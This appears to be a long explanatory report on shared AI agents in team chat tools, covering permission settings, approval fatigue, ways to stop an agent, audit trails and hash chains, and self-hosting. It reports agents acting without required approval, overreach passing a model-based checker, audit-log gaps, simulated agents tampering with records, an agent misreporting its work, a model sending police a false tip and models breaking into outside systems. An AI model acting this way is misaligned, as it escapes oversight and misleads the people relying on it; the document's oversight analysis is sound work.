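An approval can cover a single action, the rest of a session, or every similar action until someone withdraws it. Lasting approvals are riskier with a shared agent, because colleagues who weren't there when the approval was given may later rely on it. If Ben permanently allows the agent to release the invoicing program, it might release a change Dana asks for next week without asking him again. The one-time grants that Anthropic was planning in June would avoid this.

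Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, studied how agents handle the limits users set. They reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and classified them in three ways:

- **How the user states a limit.** The user might choose from a fixed list such as "always", "once" and "never", write a rule in plain English, or write code. Some systems don't let users state limits at all.
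- **How the system turns that into a rule.** It might use the choice exactly as given, have a model interpret it, or have a model predict what the user would want.
- **How the system enforces the rule.** It might rely on the agent to comply, have a second model judge each action, use ordinary software, or ask the user every time.

The proposals mostly aimed to require little work from the user, define rules precisely, and enforce them the same way every time. None fully achieved all three.

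The researchers then tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set up a fresh account for each and, where they could, granted a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder. They gave each agent tasks under every available setting, then withdrew the permissions and repeated the tasks.

| Agent | What the user could set | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
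| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | It created an email draft without asking under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder | Old sessions kept their access, and users couldn't revoke it in the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action | Users couldn't approve in advance or turn the prompts off |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | It opened Gmail in its remote browser without any permission setting |
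| Codex | Prompts, or an optional model that reviews actions | The reviewer was off by default, and covered every tool in the session when on |

The Claude chatbot's log marked the draft as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, but someone who picks "Needs approval" can't tell which other actions will go through without a prompt, and the only stricter setting blocks the tool completely.

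Michael and Roesner could observe only how these products behaved because the code is closed, and vendors may have changed the products since the study. They also tested each agent with only one user. Only one of the 21 proposals considered that a person sharing the agent might be malicious, so research on permissions has barely addressed group chat.

### When the person who asked also approves

Many companies have a two-person rule for code, under which nobody can change an important program alone. Code hosts such as GitHub and GitLab can enforce this by preventing authors from approving their own pull requests. Suppose Ben asks Claude to change how the program rounds tax. Claude opens a draft pull request under the Claude GitHub App, and Ben reviews and approves it. Because the app is the recorded author, Ben's approval satisfies a rule based only on authorship, even though he is the only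 person who has considered the change.

Ben's review has some value because he didn't write the code and may well catch the agent's mistakes. But he won't catch mistakes in his own instructions. If he has the rounding backwards, the agent will write it that way and he will approve it. If he wants to divert payments to himself, the agent will write that code too, without objecting.

A code host can close this gap by also refusing approval from whoever requested the work. When GitHub launched its Copilot coding agent in 2025, it didn't let the developer who asked for a pull request approve it. Cursor opens pull requests under a user's name, which has a similar effect when only one person steers the agent. But if Ben started a change and Chen was steering when the agent opened the pull request, it would carry Chen's name, and a rule that only stops authors from approving their own pull requests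 would let Ben approve it.

Shared agents make independent approval harder because so many people can steer a task. The strictest rule would bar everyone who steered the task from approving the result. In the billing channel, that would leave nobody to review the tax change, because Ben and Chen both gave instructions about it and Alice can't read code. A small team could avoid this by keeping one engineer out of the thread until the review, but it would lose some of the collaboration that vendors advertise.

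Cognition's Jeff Wang told Nuñez that a human still approves every merge, but he suspects that within a year changes will "just go through automatically".

### Approving by habit

Claude Code asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files, unless the user chooses another mode. Users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfectly attentive person would accept the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless.

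*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence because it followed the same people over time. It studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents on public GitHub repositories in 2025. Between the earliest tenth of each person's reviews and the latest tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The reviewers who became much more likely to approve also cut back most on comments.

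The pull requests weren't getting smaller, and approval of human-written ones in the same repositories fell over roughly the same months. Still, coding agents improved during 2025, and the researchers didn't measure the code's quality, so some of the rise may reflect trust the agents had earned. Reviewers' median response time also grew, from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues think a growing backlog explains this better than slower reading.

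*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user. Some reports fell into both groups.

Setting rules in advance would reduce the number of prompts, but it may let more overreach through. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

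Claude Tag's model-based check, called auto mode, avoids tiring people out. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't sway it with a persuasive excuse. Anthropic tested the Claude Code version with the checker running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

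In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. "Clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorise overwriting the code's history. Claude Code normally has one user, but a checker in the billing channel could misread remarks from Ben, Chen and Alice, and would also have to determine whose permission counted. Anthropic says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

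It makes sense to let software handle routine actions and ask people only about the few that are hard to reverse, such as sending invoices or releasing the program. Slack's guide recommends a similar approach, warning that constant confirmations train people to click without reading. In Claude Code, users can mark certain actions that will always prompt a person, even in auto mode. For code review, Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person.

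### Watching and steering

Anyone in a channel can redirect Claude by replying in its thread, but first they have to notice that something is wrong. During a longer task, Claude ticks off items in a checklist by editing its first message. Slack doesn't notify people about edits, so Alice would have to open the thread to see that Claude had moved on to the invoices. She can also send "!status" to find out whether Claude is still working, but not what it is working on.

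Deleting a reply doesn't withdraw an instruction that Claude has already read. If Ben posts the wrong customer list and deletes his reply, Claude keeps the version it read and isn't notified of the deletion. If he edits the reply instead, Claude gets a note showing both versions, but the edit doesn't start a new task. Anthropic advises people to post the correction as a new reply. Deleting the thread's first message stops the work and closes the session, but anything Claude has already posted or saved elsewhere stays there.

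### Ways to stop a shared agent

The quickest way to halt a task in Claude Tag is the Stop button in the thread. Slack has also added a stop button to its Agents tab, which lists each agent's sessions. Stronger measures are removing Claude from a channel, revoking its credentials and deleting what it has stored. In this table, a routine is a scheduled job or other standing task. An administrator is an owner of the company's Claude account or, for most of these steps, someone an owner has authorized.

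| Step | Who can take it | What it does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mute the thread | Members who may use Claude | Stops replies in that thread | Other threads and routines |
| Press Stop | Members, but not guests | Halts the current work | The session and its context |
| Remove Claude from the channel | Members | Stops it reading and posting there | Memory and routines, which return if someone adds it back |
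| Turn off the channel's switch | Administrator | Stops responses even if someone invites it back | All stored data |
| Remove the channel's settings | Administrator | Deletes its sessions, memory and routines | Possibly Claude itself, using access inherited from the workspace |
| Delete the access bundle | Administrator | Revokes its credentials wherever it applied | Memory, routines and transcripts |
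| Uninstall the app | Administrator | Removes Claude and deletes the workspace's Claude data | The bundles, which belong to the organisation |

The steps further down don't always stop Claude more completely. After an administrator removes a channel's settings, Claude can still answer there with whatever the workspace provides, so Anthropic advises removing Claude from the channel first. But if Chen removes Claude because a Monday report is wrong, and a colleague invites it back months later, the report resumes. Sending "!scheduled" before removing Claude lists the channel's routines, so somebody can deal with the faulty one.

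Users can also silence Claude by accident. Clicking the thumbs-down button under one of its replies mutes the thread, but reacting with a thumbs-down emoji doesn't.

Any member can be allowed to press Stop even if only some people have standing to release the agent from a promise, because stopping is a much smaller power than cancelling. Claude posts the name of whoever stopped it and keeps the session, so if Chen halts Ben's invoices by mistake, Ben can see what happened and tell Claude to continue. A wrongly approved batch of invoices can't be fixed that way, so it makes sense to let many people stop an agent but only a few approve its riskiest actions. Mattermost's rule is strict about both approval and rejection, since onlookers can do neither.

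If the agent is emailing the wrong invoices, someone should press Stop first and deal with its access afterwards. Deleting the bundle alone may be too slow, because a running session can keep a revoked credential for a short time. An administrator could also cancel the credential at the email service. None of these steps recalls invoices already sent, so someone will have to find out which customers received one.

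## What the record of an agent's actions can show

An audit trail is the stored record of what an agent did, when, with which credential and at whose request. A shared agent leaves part of this trail in each system it uses. If a billing agent emails the wrong invoices, for example, the email service's log will probably show which customers received them, but it is less likely to show who asked the agent to send them or where the agent got the wrong figures.

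### Five questions about one pull request

Suppose Ben asks Claude in the billing channel to change how the invoicing program rounds tax. Claude checks some old invoices in the data warehouse and opens a pull request, which Chen approves. A month later, a customer complains about the tax on a bill. Whoever investigates may have five questions, and no single log contains all the answers.

| Question | Slack thread | Claude Tag's Audit view | GitHub | Warehouse's log |
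|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Claude's description of its work | The task and its network calls | The exact lines that changed | The query |
| Under which account? | The Claude app | The agent identity | The Claude GitHub App | A service account |
| At whose request? | Ben's message and any replies | Not in Anthropic's description | A link to the thread | Nothing |
| What had the agent read? | The messages as they look now | Which systems it contacted | The code at the time | Which data it asked for |
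| Why did it do this? | Claude's explanation | Nothing | Claude's description of the change | Nothing |

GitHub is the most reliable source for the first question because it stores the old and new code, so the investigator doesn't have to trust Claude's summary. It also shows Chen's approval under his own name. The investigator can find Ben by following the link from the pull request to the Slack thread. The Audit view is most useful for actions that nobody in the channel noticed. Anthropic says it lists every task in the organisation and all network calls made under the agent identity.

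It is harder to establish what Claude had read. The thread may be incomplete, because someone may since have edited or deleted the message that misled Claude. A GitHub page may also not display every comment that Claude read. The best evidence would be a transcript of the session that includes the text the model received.

These logs can't show why Claude made the change, because the only explanations in them are Claude's own. Ben's intention may be unclear too. South points out that clicking a button in ordinary software leaves a clear record of what the user wanted, while an agent has to interpret loose requests. A thread in which Ben wrote "sort out the rounding" doesn't prove that he wanted Claude to change last year's invoices.

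Slack advises developers to log which channels an agent accessed, what it did, who triggered the request and which model it used. For each response, it also suggests recording the tools the agent called and whether it accomplished what the user asked. These records cover the first three questions fairly well but leave out the text the agent read. The suggested record has room for one user per response, so an investigator would need to compare the records of several responses to see that Ben, Chen and Alice all shaped the tax change.

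### Who appears to have acted

When an agent uses someone's account, the log may make it look as though that person did the work. For example, an accounting system's log might show that Alice opened forty customer files at seven in the evening. If Claude sometimes uses her connection and the log records nothing else, a reader can't tell from it whether Alice or Claude opened the files.

South warns that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, and wants systems to record both the person who delegated the work and the agent that did it. Block's delegated tokens do this. Microsoft 365 Copilot uses the permissions of the person it is helping, but its log also distinguishes the user from the agent. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, when Copilot opens a file, the log contains a "Copilot interaction" for that user instead of the usual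 entry for a person opening a file.

When Claude uses a service account, nobody will mistake its work for a user's, but the target system doesn't record who requested the work. Suppose the data warehouse's log shows two queries from Claude at 17:02, one for failed payments and one for every customer's address. Ben and Dana each had a thread open with Claude at the time. To find out who requested each query, an investigator would have to compare the times and contents of the queries with the two threads, which might not be enough if Ben and Dana had asked for similar things.

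A pull request avoids this guesswork because it links to its thread. A company could tell Claude to include a similar link in a comment in each database query. But Claude might omit it, and an injected instruction could make it link to somebody else's thread. It would be safer for software outside the model, such as the proxy that attaches the credential, to add the link.

There is no settled standard yet for recording what an agent did and who authorised it. South found in October 2025 that no popular protocol supported agents shared by a group. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on identity for AI agents. NIST invited comments on how organisations could keep tamper-proof logs of what agents do and tie each action to a person's authorisation, but the paper imposed no requirements.

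### Signatures and hash chains

Comparing logs is only useful if nobody has altered them. In Buzz, every message, reaction, review approval and code change is an event signed by its author, and Block keeps people's and agents' events in one log. A team that does all its work in Buzz therefore has fewer records to match up, and anyone can check whether an event's text has changed since its author signed it.

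A valid signature proves that someone or something used the key to sign exactly that text, but not who prompted the agent. If a message releasing the invoicing program carries the agent's signature, Ben may have asked for the release, the agent may have followed instructions hidden in a customer's complaint, or a thief may have signed the message with the key. The owner's authorisation doesn't show who asked for this release either.

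Signatures also don't reveal deletions. If someone removes Ben's request from the log, every remaining message still has a valid signature. A hash chain can expose the gap. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns any data into a short code in such a way that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same code. Each entry e(i) gets a code h(i) that depends on the entry and on the code before it:

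h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

A toy version with small numbers shows how this works. Let each entry be a number, start with h(0) = 0, and let H(a, b) be the last two digits of 7a + 3b. In the last column, someone has rewritten the first entry to list Dana as the requester, changing its number from 14 to 15.

| Entry | e(i) | Original code h(i) | Code after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ben asks for the tax change | 14 | 7×0 + 3×14 = 42, so **42** | 7×0 + 3×15 = 45, so **45** |
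| 2. The agent opens a pull request | 52 | 7×42 + 3×52 = 450, so **50** | 7×45 + 3×52 = 471, so **71** |
| 3. Chen approves it | 37 | 7×50 + 3×37 = 461, so **61** | 7×71 + 3×37 = 608, so **08** |

If the culprit changes only the first entry, anyone who recalculates its code gets 45, while the log still shows 42. Deleting an entry also breaks the chain. Without the second entry, the code for Chen's approval would be 05 instead of 61. The toy function has only a hundred possible codes, so different entries would often share one. SHA-256, a widely used real function, has about 10⁷⁷.

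However, someone who controls the whole log can replace all the codes, and the new chain of 45, 71 and 08 passes every check. The documentation for *graudit*, a software library for keeping audit logs, warns that a chain detects partial tampering but doesn't stop someone with full database access from regenerating it.

The remedy is to keep a copy of the latest code, 61, where that person can't change it, perhaps with an outside auditor. The auditor will then notice that the third code has become 08. TYPO3's *Audit evidence*, which describes an audit log for a website management system, distinguishes two places to keep the copy. A copy elsewhere in the same database reveals tampering by an intruder who can change only the log. If the intruder can also change that copy, only one kept outside the database will reveal that the chain was rebuilt. If the company makes a copy only once a day, up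 to a day's entries are left unprotected.

Buzz combines both techniques, with a separate chain for each community. Whoever runs the server couldn't forge Dana's signature on Ben's request without her key, but could delete his request and rebuild the chain from the remaining entries. MemClaw (2026), a software vendor, notes that each company's own server operates the chain and writes to it asynchronously. An entry can therefore be added slightly after the event it records, and in principle a crash in between could leave a gap.

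Block's front page for Buzz lists the audit log among the features that already work, but doesn't mention an outside copy of the latest code. A company may be content to trust its own server, but if it expects to show the log to a customer in a dispute, it should arrange for an outside copy before the dispute begins.

### Missing entries

A hash chain can only protect entries that the software wrote. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, was testing a product that relied on Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log when he noticed that some file accesses were missing. He found that he could cause this by asking Copilot to summarise a file and not link to it. Copilot wrote the summary, but the log didn't show that it had opened the file.

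An employee about to join a competitor could have used this trick to read files without leaving a record. The record could also be missing by chance, as first happened to Korman. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the problem a year earlier. Microsoft rated it "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August, but told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers. Companies relying on earlier logs therefore had no warning from Microsoft that those logs might be incomplete.

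Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the fix with the same kind of request and found the file's details in the new record. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports no specific harm. This is weak reassurance, because the missing audit records are the ones that would have shown misuse.

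The log may also miss changes to the agent itself. In August 2025, researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, tested Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that the log omitted four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation said it would include: changing an agent's login settings, changing its conversation logging, sharing it with other users and publishing a new version.

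Someone with editing rights could have combined these gaps by removing the login requirement, turning off conversation logging and publishing the changed agent, then questioning it anonymously to extract its data. Microsoft's separate log of Copilot conversations wouldn't have recorded those questions either, because it covers only users who have logged in.

Microsoft fixed all four gaps by October, but in November Datadog found that changes to login settings and conversation logging were again missing from the log. One of these two types of change then began to appear some of the time. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

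Datadog found the gaps by making each change, waiting 24 hours and looking for the log entry. A company can test its own agent the same way. For the billing channel, Chen could ask Claude to open a harmless pull request and query a test table, then check that both actions appear in the logs where he expects them. He would need to repeat the test even if it succeeded, because Microsoft's logging worked in October and failed again a month later.

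### The agent's own account

When the logs are incomplete, investigators can ask the agent what it did, but its answer may be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Ash reported that a secret was gone while the email containing it was still in the owner's mailbox. An agent's explanation of why it acted is even weaker evidence, because the model writes it afterwards and it may not match what produced the action.

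An agent might also interfere with the records. On its alignment research blog, Anthropic describes simulated cases in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. These simulations don't indicate how often a workplace agent would do such things, but they are a good reason to have the harness or the target system write the log, and to store it where the agent has no permission to edit it.

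Some of an agent's claims are easy to check. If Claude says it changed the rounding only for this year's invoices, Chen can compare the old and new code. Alice can check a tax figure from Claude more easily if the reply names the document it came from, which is one reason Slack encourages developers to have agents cite their sources.

### Records that nobody reads

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder without being asked to. In an automated test, the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the street named on the page. The page gave no description of the killer, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports.

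Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the model submitted the form. The police then found the tip in the website's own records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They hadn't known about it until Anthropic told them, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

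The spam filter kept the tip from wasting detectives' time. Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had minimal effect outside its tests. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Searching stored records later can also miss incidents. After learning that Claude might have reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems. The search left out a set of transcripts that Anthropic hadn't realised came from tests with internet access. In August, staff gathering material for the independent evaluator METR came across that set, which contained a fourth break-in, from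 January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%, for Claude to review. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Few companies could afford a search on this scale, and it still depended on the first scan looking for the right signs.

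A billing channel produces far fewer records, but its members won't read every entry either. The company could instead choose a few events that always alert a named person, such as the agent submitting a form on an outside website, querying far more customer records than usual, or losing part of its logging. Ordinary queries could stay in the log until somebody needs them.

### Who answers for what the agent did

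A log may show that Claude sent the wrong invoices, but Claude can't refund a customer or appear in court, and as far as the customer is concerned, the company sent them. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

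Inside the company, responsibility depends on details that a good record can supply. If Ben told Claude to round the tax the wrong way, the mistake began with him, although Chen had a chance to catch it in review. If Ben's instruction was clear and Claude misread it, the company should look at whether Chen had enough time and information to review the change properly. If Claude followed instructions hidden in a complaint, the larger problem is that somebody gave an agent that reads strangers' messages the power to change invoices, not that Ben forwarded the complaint.

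The name in the log can mislead readers about who is responsible for an agent's actions. If the agent uses an employee's account, that employee may be blamed for something they never saw. If it uses a service account, everyone in the channel can blame the agent. A company can reduce both risks by naming a person to answer for each standing task before it starts, and naming a replacement when that person leaves. The responsible person needs access to the task's records and the power to stop it, or they will be answerable for something they can't control.

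Several causes combined in the false murder tip. Claude invented the sighting. Its instructions barred it from logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic's monitoring then didn't catch the submission for weeks. The police criticized the company, saying technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

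### What the record costs the staff

The fullest audit trail would store everything people wrote to the agent and everything it read, including a lot of staff conversation. If Chen asks the agent to move a meeting because he has a medical appointment, the record of his request reveals the appointment. Administrators may learn of it even if he asks in a private channel, because they can read Claude's notes.

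Copilot's records could also widen the search for evidence in a lawsuit, according to a warning from the law firm Redgrave reported in Microsoft 365 for IT Pros. If the records show that Copilot consulted a file while answering someone's question, the other side may demand the file, even if Copilot opened it only briefly. The fix that restored missing file names to the audit log therefore also gave opposing lawyers more files to request.

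A company might use the records to judge its staff. Slack's suggested log includes the user, the outcome and the number of retries for each response. Developers need this data to find faults in an agent, but a manager could use it to rank employees by how often they needed the agent's help. Staff who expect this may stop asking questions in the channel, and the team would lose the shared view of the work that made the agent useful.

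The EU's AI Act sets rules on logging and notifying workers only for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and companies using them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. These rules would probably cover an agent that the company uses to evaluate its engineers' performance or to assign tasks according to their behaviour, but normally not one that only fixes invoicing code.

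The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for employment systems, so an employer needs to check which date now applies. Privacy and employment laws may also require notice or limit monitoring, even where the agent isn't high-risk.

How long to keep the records is a separate decision for each system. Anthropic says that conversations in Slack follow the company's own Slack retention policy, and that Claude's copies are deleted within 30 days if the company uninstalls the app. If Slack deletes threads after 90 days, the pull request for the tax change will still exist, but it will link to a deleted thread that explained the change. Keeping every thread for years would prevent this, but it would also preserve the record of Chen's medical appointment.

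A company could keep a short entry for each action for several years, recording the time, the account, the requester and the approver, and delete the conversations much sooner. It could still trace the tax change to Ben and Chen after a late complaint, but could no longer check what Alice had told Claude about the rounding. For changes to tax or payments, it might therefore copy the relevant instructions into the pull request before deleting the thread.

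## What self-hosting an agent means, part by part

Slack, GitHub and Anthropic hold most of the billing channel's records, because the channel, the code and the agent all run on their machines. A company can instead self-host, which means running software on machines it controls. Few companies self-host everything an agent depends on, so two "self-hosted agents" can send very different data outside the company.

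An agent in a team channel depends on five parts: the chat server, the code host, the harness, the language model and the connected tools. If a vendor runs one of these, the vendor's systems handle the data, and the vendor decides when to update the software and can withdraw it. If the company runs the part itself, its administrators get most of that control.

### Who controls each part

The chat server stores the conversation. On a self-hosted server, whoever administers the database can usually read private channels. Buzz's server, for example, has to be able to read messages because it indexes their text for search. But agents in Buzz encrypt their memory and cost records, and the server can read only where to send them.

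The company can upgrade its chat server when it likes, rewrite it if the licence allows, or shut it down. A vendor may still keep some control through the licence. For example, if a Mattermost customer moves to a cheaper plan, the software deactivates any agents above the new plan's limit.

A self-hosted code host works much the same way. On a self-managed GitLab server, the company's administrators can read the repositories and choose when to upgrade. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, they can also set each agent tool to run without asking, to ask the user first, or never to run.

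Everything the agent reads passes through the harness. Claude Tag's harness runs on Anthropic's machines, but Claude Code, Codex and goose (Block's open-source harness) can run on the company's own machines. Whoever administers the machine can read the agent's files and stop the agent. In Buzz, the machine may be an employee's laptop, in which case the agent stops when the employee closes the lid.

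The model receives whatever text the harness sends it. A vendor can change or retire a model it rents out, but an open-weight model the company has downloaded stays the same until someone replaces the file. A company that runs its own model still has to determine who inside the company can read the text. Mattermost warns that anyone with full access to its agent settings can send what people say to agents, including private messages, to a service that person controls.

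Each connected tool has its own operator. If the billing agent emails invoices through an outside service, that service receives the customers' addresses even if the company hosts everything else. An administrator can disconnect the tool, and the tool's operator can block the agent.

### What the hosting terms mean

Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence to change and share it. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run, though its maker may keep the training data secret. On-premises software runs on the company's own hardware, while a self-hosted server may be a rented virtual machine that the company controls.

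A disconnected, or "air-gapped", system has no route to the internet. Mattermost's *Can Agentic AI Work in Air-Gapped Environments?* distinguishes this from an isolated network, which lets some traffic out through a restricted gateway.

For any two of these five terms, at least one of the following set-ups fits one term but not the other.

| Set-up | Self-hosted server | Open-source server | Open-weight model | On-premises server | Disconnected |
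|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buzz hosted by Block, with Claude | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Slack, with the open-weight model GLM rented from a vendor | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| GitLab's paid edition on a rented server, with Claude | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| GitLab's paid edition on the company's own hardware, with Claude | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

A disconnected system doesn't have to be self-hosted either. Amazon runs air-gapped cloud regions for secret government work, and its customers there use AI models on Amazon's machines.

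### How Buzz works

Buzz's server is a Nostr relay, a program that receives signed messages, stores them and passes them on. Suppose Ben writes "fix the rounding" in a Buzz channel. His app signs the message with his key and sends it to the relay, which checks the signature and stores the message as an event in Postgres, a database. Redis, a fast store for short-lived data, helps the relay pass the event to everyone connected. Larger files, such as pictures, go into an object store like the ones cloud companies rent out.

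A bridge program called buzz-acp then hands Ben's message to the agent's harness, which could be Claude Code, Codex or goose. The harness calls its model, uses its tools and posts a reply signed with the agent's own key. The bridge uses the Agent Client Protocol, a shared standard for connecting harnesses to other programs, so a team can replace one harness with another and keep using the same channel.

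Outside harnesses can join too. Nous Research's *Buzz Integration* describes three ways to connect the company's agent, Hermes. In the easiest, Buzz's desktop app finds Hermes on the user's computer and starts it. Nous Research warns that the app then automatically approves all of the agent's tool permissions, and advises letting only the owner use such an agent. If Ben let the whole channel use his, a colleague could have it run commands on Ben's computer, and Ben wouldn't be asked to approve them.

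Buzz also hosts repositories in Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code. It keeps the files in the object store, with a small pointer that marks the current version. When an agent submits a change, Buzz saves the new files, then moves the pointer only if nobody else has moved it in the meantime. Block designed this for groups of agents that submit many changes at once and might otherwise overwrite each other's work.

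People and agents can open issues, review pull requests and merge them inside Buzz using Projects, its code-hosting feature. Block's *Projects in Buzz* says the command-line tools for this are further along than the graphical interface. It describes Buzz as still in beta and Projects as an experiment.

Block released Buzz under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. In late August, Block listed channels, direct messages, search, the desktop app, the harness bridge, automated workflows and Git hosting as working. Phone apps and approval steps in workflows were unfinished. Push notifications were still an idea with no code, so an agent that needed a decision from Alice in the evening could not alert her phone.

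### Mattermost Agents with a local model

Mattermost's agents are an add-on to its chat server. To use a local model, an administrator runs an open-weight model in a program such as Ollama or vLLM and gives Mattermost the program's address. The company can also host its own web search engine and the model that indexes messages for search. According to Mattermost's *Sovereign AI deployments*, the add-on contacts only the services the company has configured. Some local models call tools poorly or not at all, so Mattermost tells administrators to test tool calling before giving people the agent.

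Administrators choose among three approval policies for each tool:

| Policy | In a private message | In a channel |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The requester must accept | The requester must accept |
| Run automatically in private messages | Runs at once | The requester must accept |
| Run automatically everywhere | Runs at once | Runs at once, and everyone can see the result |

After accepting a tool's use in a channel, the requester also chooses whether to share its result or keep it private. If Alice looks up a customer's debt, she can see the figure before deciding whether Dana should see it too. A tool that runs automatically everywhere skips this choice. When another bot's message triggers an agent, the agent can use only tools of this kind, because no person is there to accept the others. Tool use in channels is still experimental, and Mattermost leaves it off until an administrator enables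 it.

Mattermost's agents used to run outside tools only through the requester's accounts or a fixed key that an administrator set up. The current version also allows shared service accounts, so a company using it has the same choice as with Claude Tag.

System administrators decide which models and tools are available, and the team that uses an agent can write its instructions. Mattermost's *When the Agent Belongs to the Team That Uses It* recommends this because the team knows its own terms and procedures. Alice, for example, could update the billing channel agent's description of the tax rules without asking the IT department.

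Self-hosting Mattermost doesn't remove the need for a licence. A server without one can't run an agent in a channel at all.

| Feature | No licence | Professional | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 1 | 3 | Unlimited |
| Agents in channels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Posting and other changes through Mattermost's own tools | No | No | Yes |
| Connections to outside tools | No | No | Yes |
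| Tool-approval policies | No | No | Yes |

The highest plan, Enterprise Advanced, adds agents that reply without being mentioned and a backup model for when the first fails. Mattermost's Entry licence counts as Enterprise for these features, so a small team should check that licence's terms first.

A team can also connect a separate harness, such as Hermes, to the free edition. Nous Research's *Mattermost Setup* explains how to add it as a bot. By default, Hermes keeps a separate conversation for each person in a channel, so Chen can't pick up where Ben left off unless an administrator changes the setting. Hermes responds to no one until the administrator lists who may use it. Everyone on the list gets full use of its tools and of the system it runs on, so the administrator couldn't give Dana only some of that access.

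*Zooid Alpha*, a listing by a developer called orivibes, describes a newer open-source app in which people and agents share a room on Matrix, an open chat protocol. As the name suggests, the app is an early test version.

### What leaves the organisation

The table compares four set-ups. In the first, the company keeps its code on GitHub. In the second, it keeps its code in Buzz and runs Claude Code on its own machine. The last two use a self-managed GitLab server.

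| Data | Claude Tag in Slack | Buzz on own servers, with Claude | Mattermost with a local open-weight model | The same, disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored messages | **Leave**, to Slack | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Stored code | **Leaves**, to GitHub | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| The agent's working files | **Leave**, to Anthropic | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Text the model reads | **Leaves**, to Anthropic | **Leaves**, to Anthropic | Stays | Stays |
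| Requests to outside tools | **Leave** | **Leave**, if connected | **Leave**, if connected | Outside tools are out of reach |

With Buzz and Claude, the company runs the chat server, the code host and the harness, but it still sends text from the channel to Anthropic. Suppose Alice asks why a customer's bill looks wrong. Claude Code finds two old threads and the customer's invoice on the company's machines, then sends them with her question to Anthropic, where the model runs. If the task takes ten more steps, the harness sends the growing conversation again at each step.

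When Block launched Buzz, it wrote, "Nothing routes through a third party unless you choose it." Renting a model means choosing to route data through a third party, although a team that has just moved its chat onto its own server may not think of it that way.

Anthropic receives only what the harness includes in its requests, not the whole archive. Those requests include any files or code the agent opens, so "stays" in the table refers only to the stored copy. An agent that can search months of messages might send out a large share of them over a year. The requests go straight from the harness to Anthropic, so an administrator who monitors only the Buzz server won't see them.

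The request sent to the model can include details about the person asking. Mattermost sends the requester's username, plus their name, job title and language if they have filled these in, according to its *What agents can see and keep*. With a rented model, the vendor's terms govern what happens to all this data.

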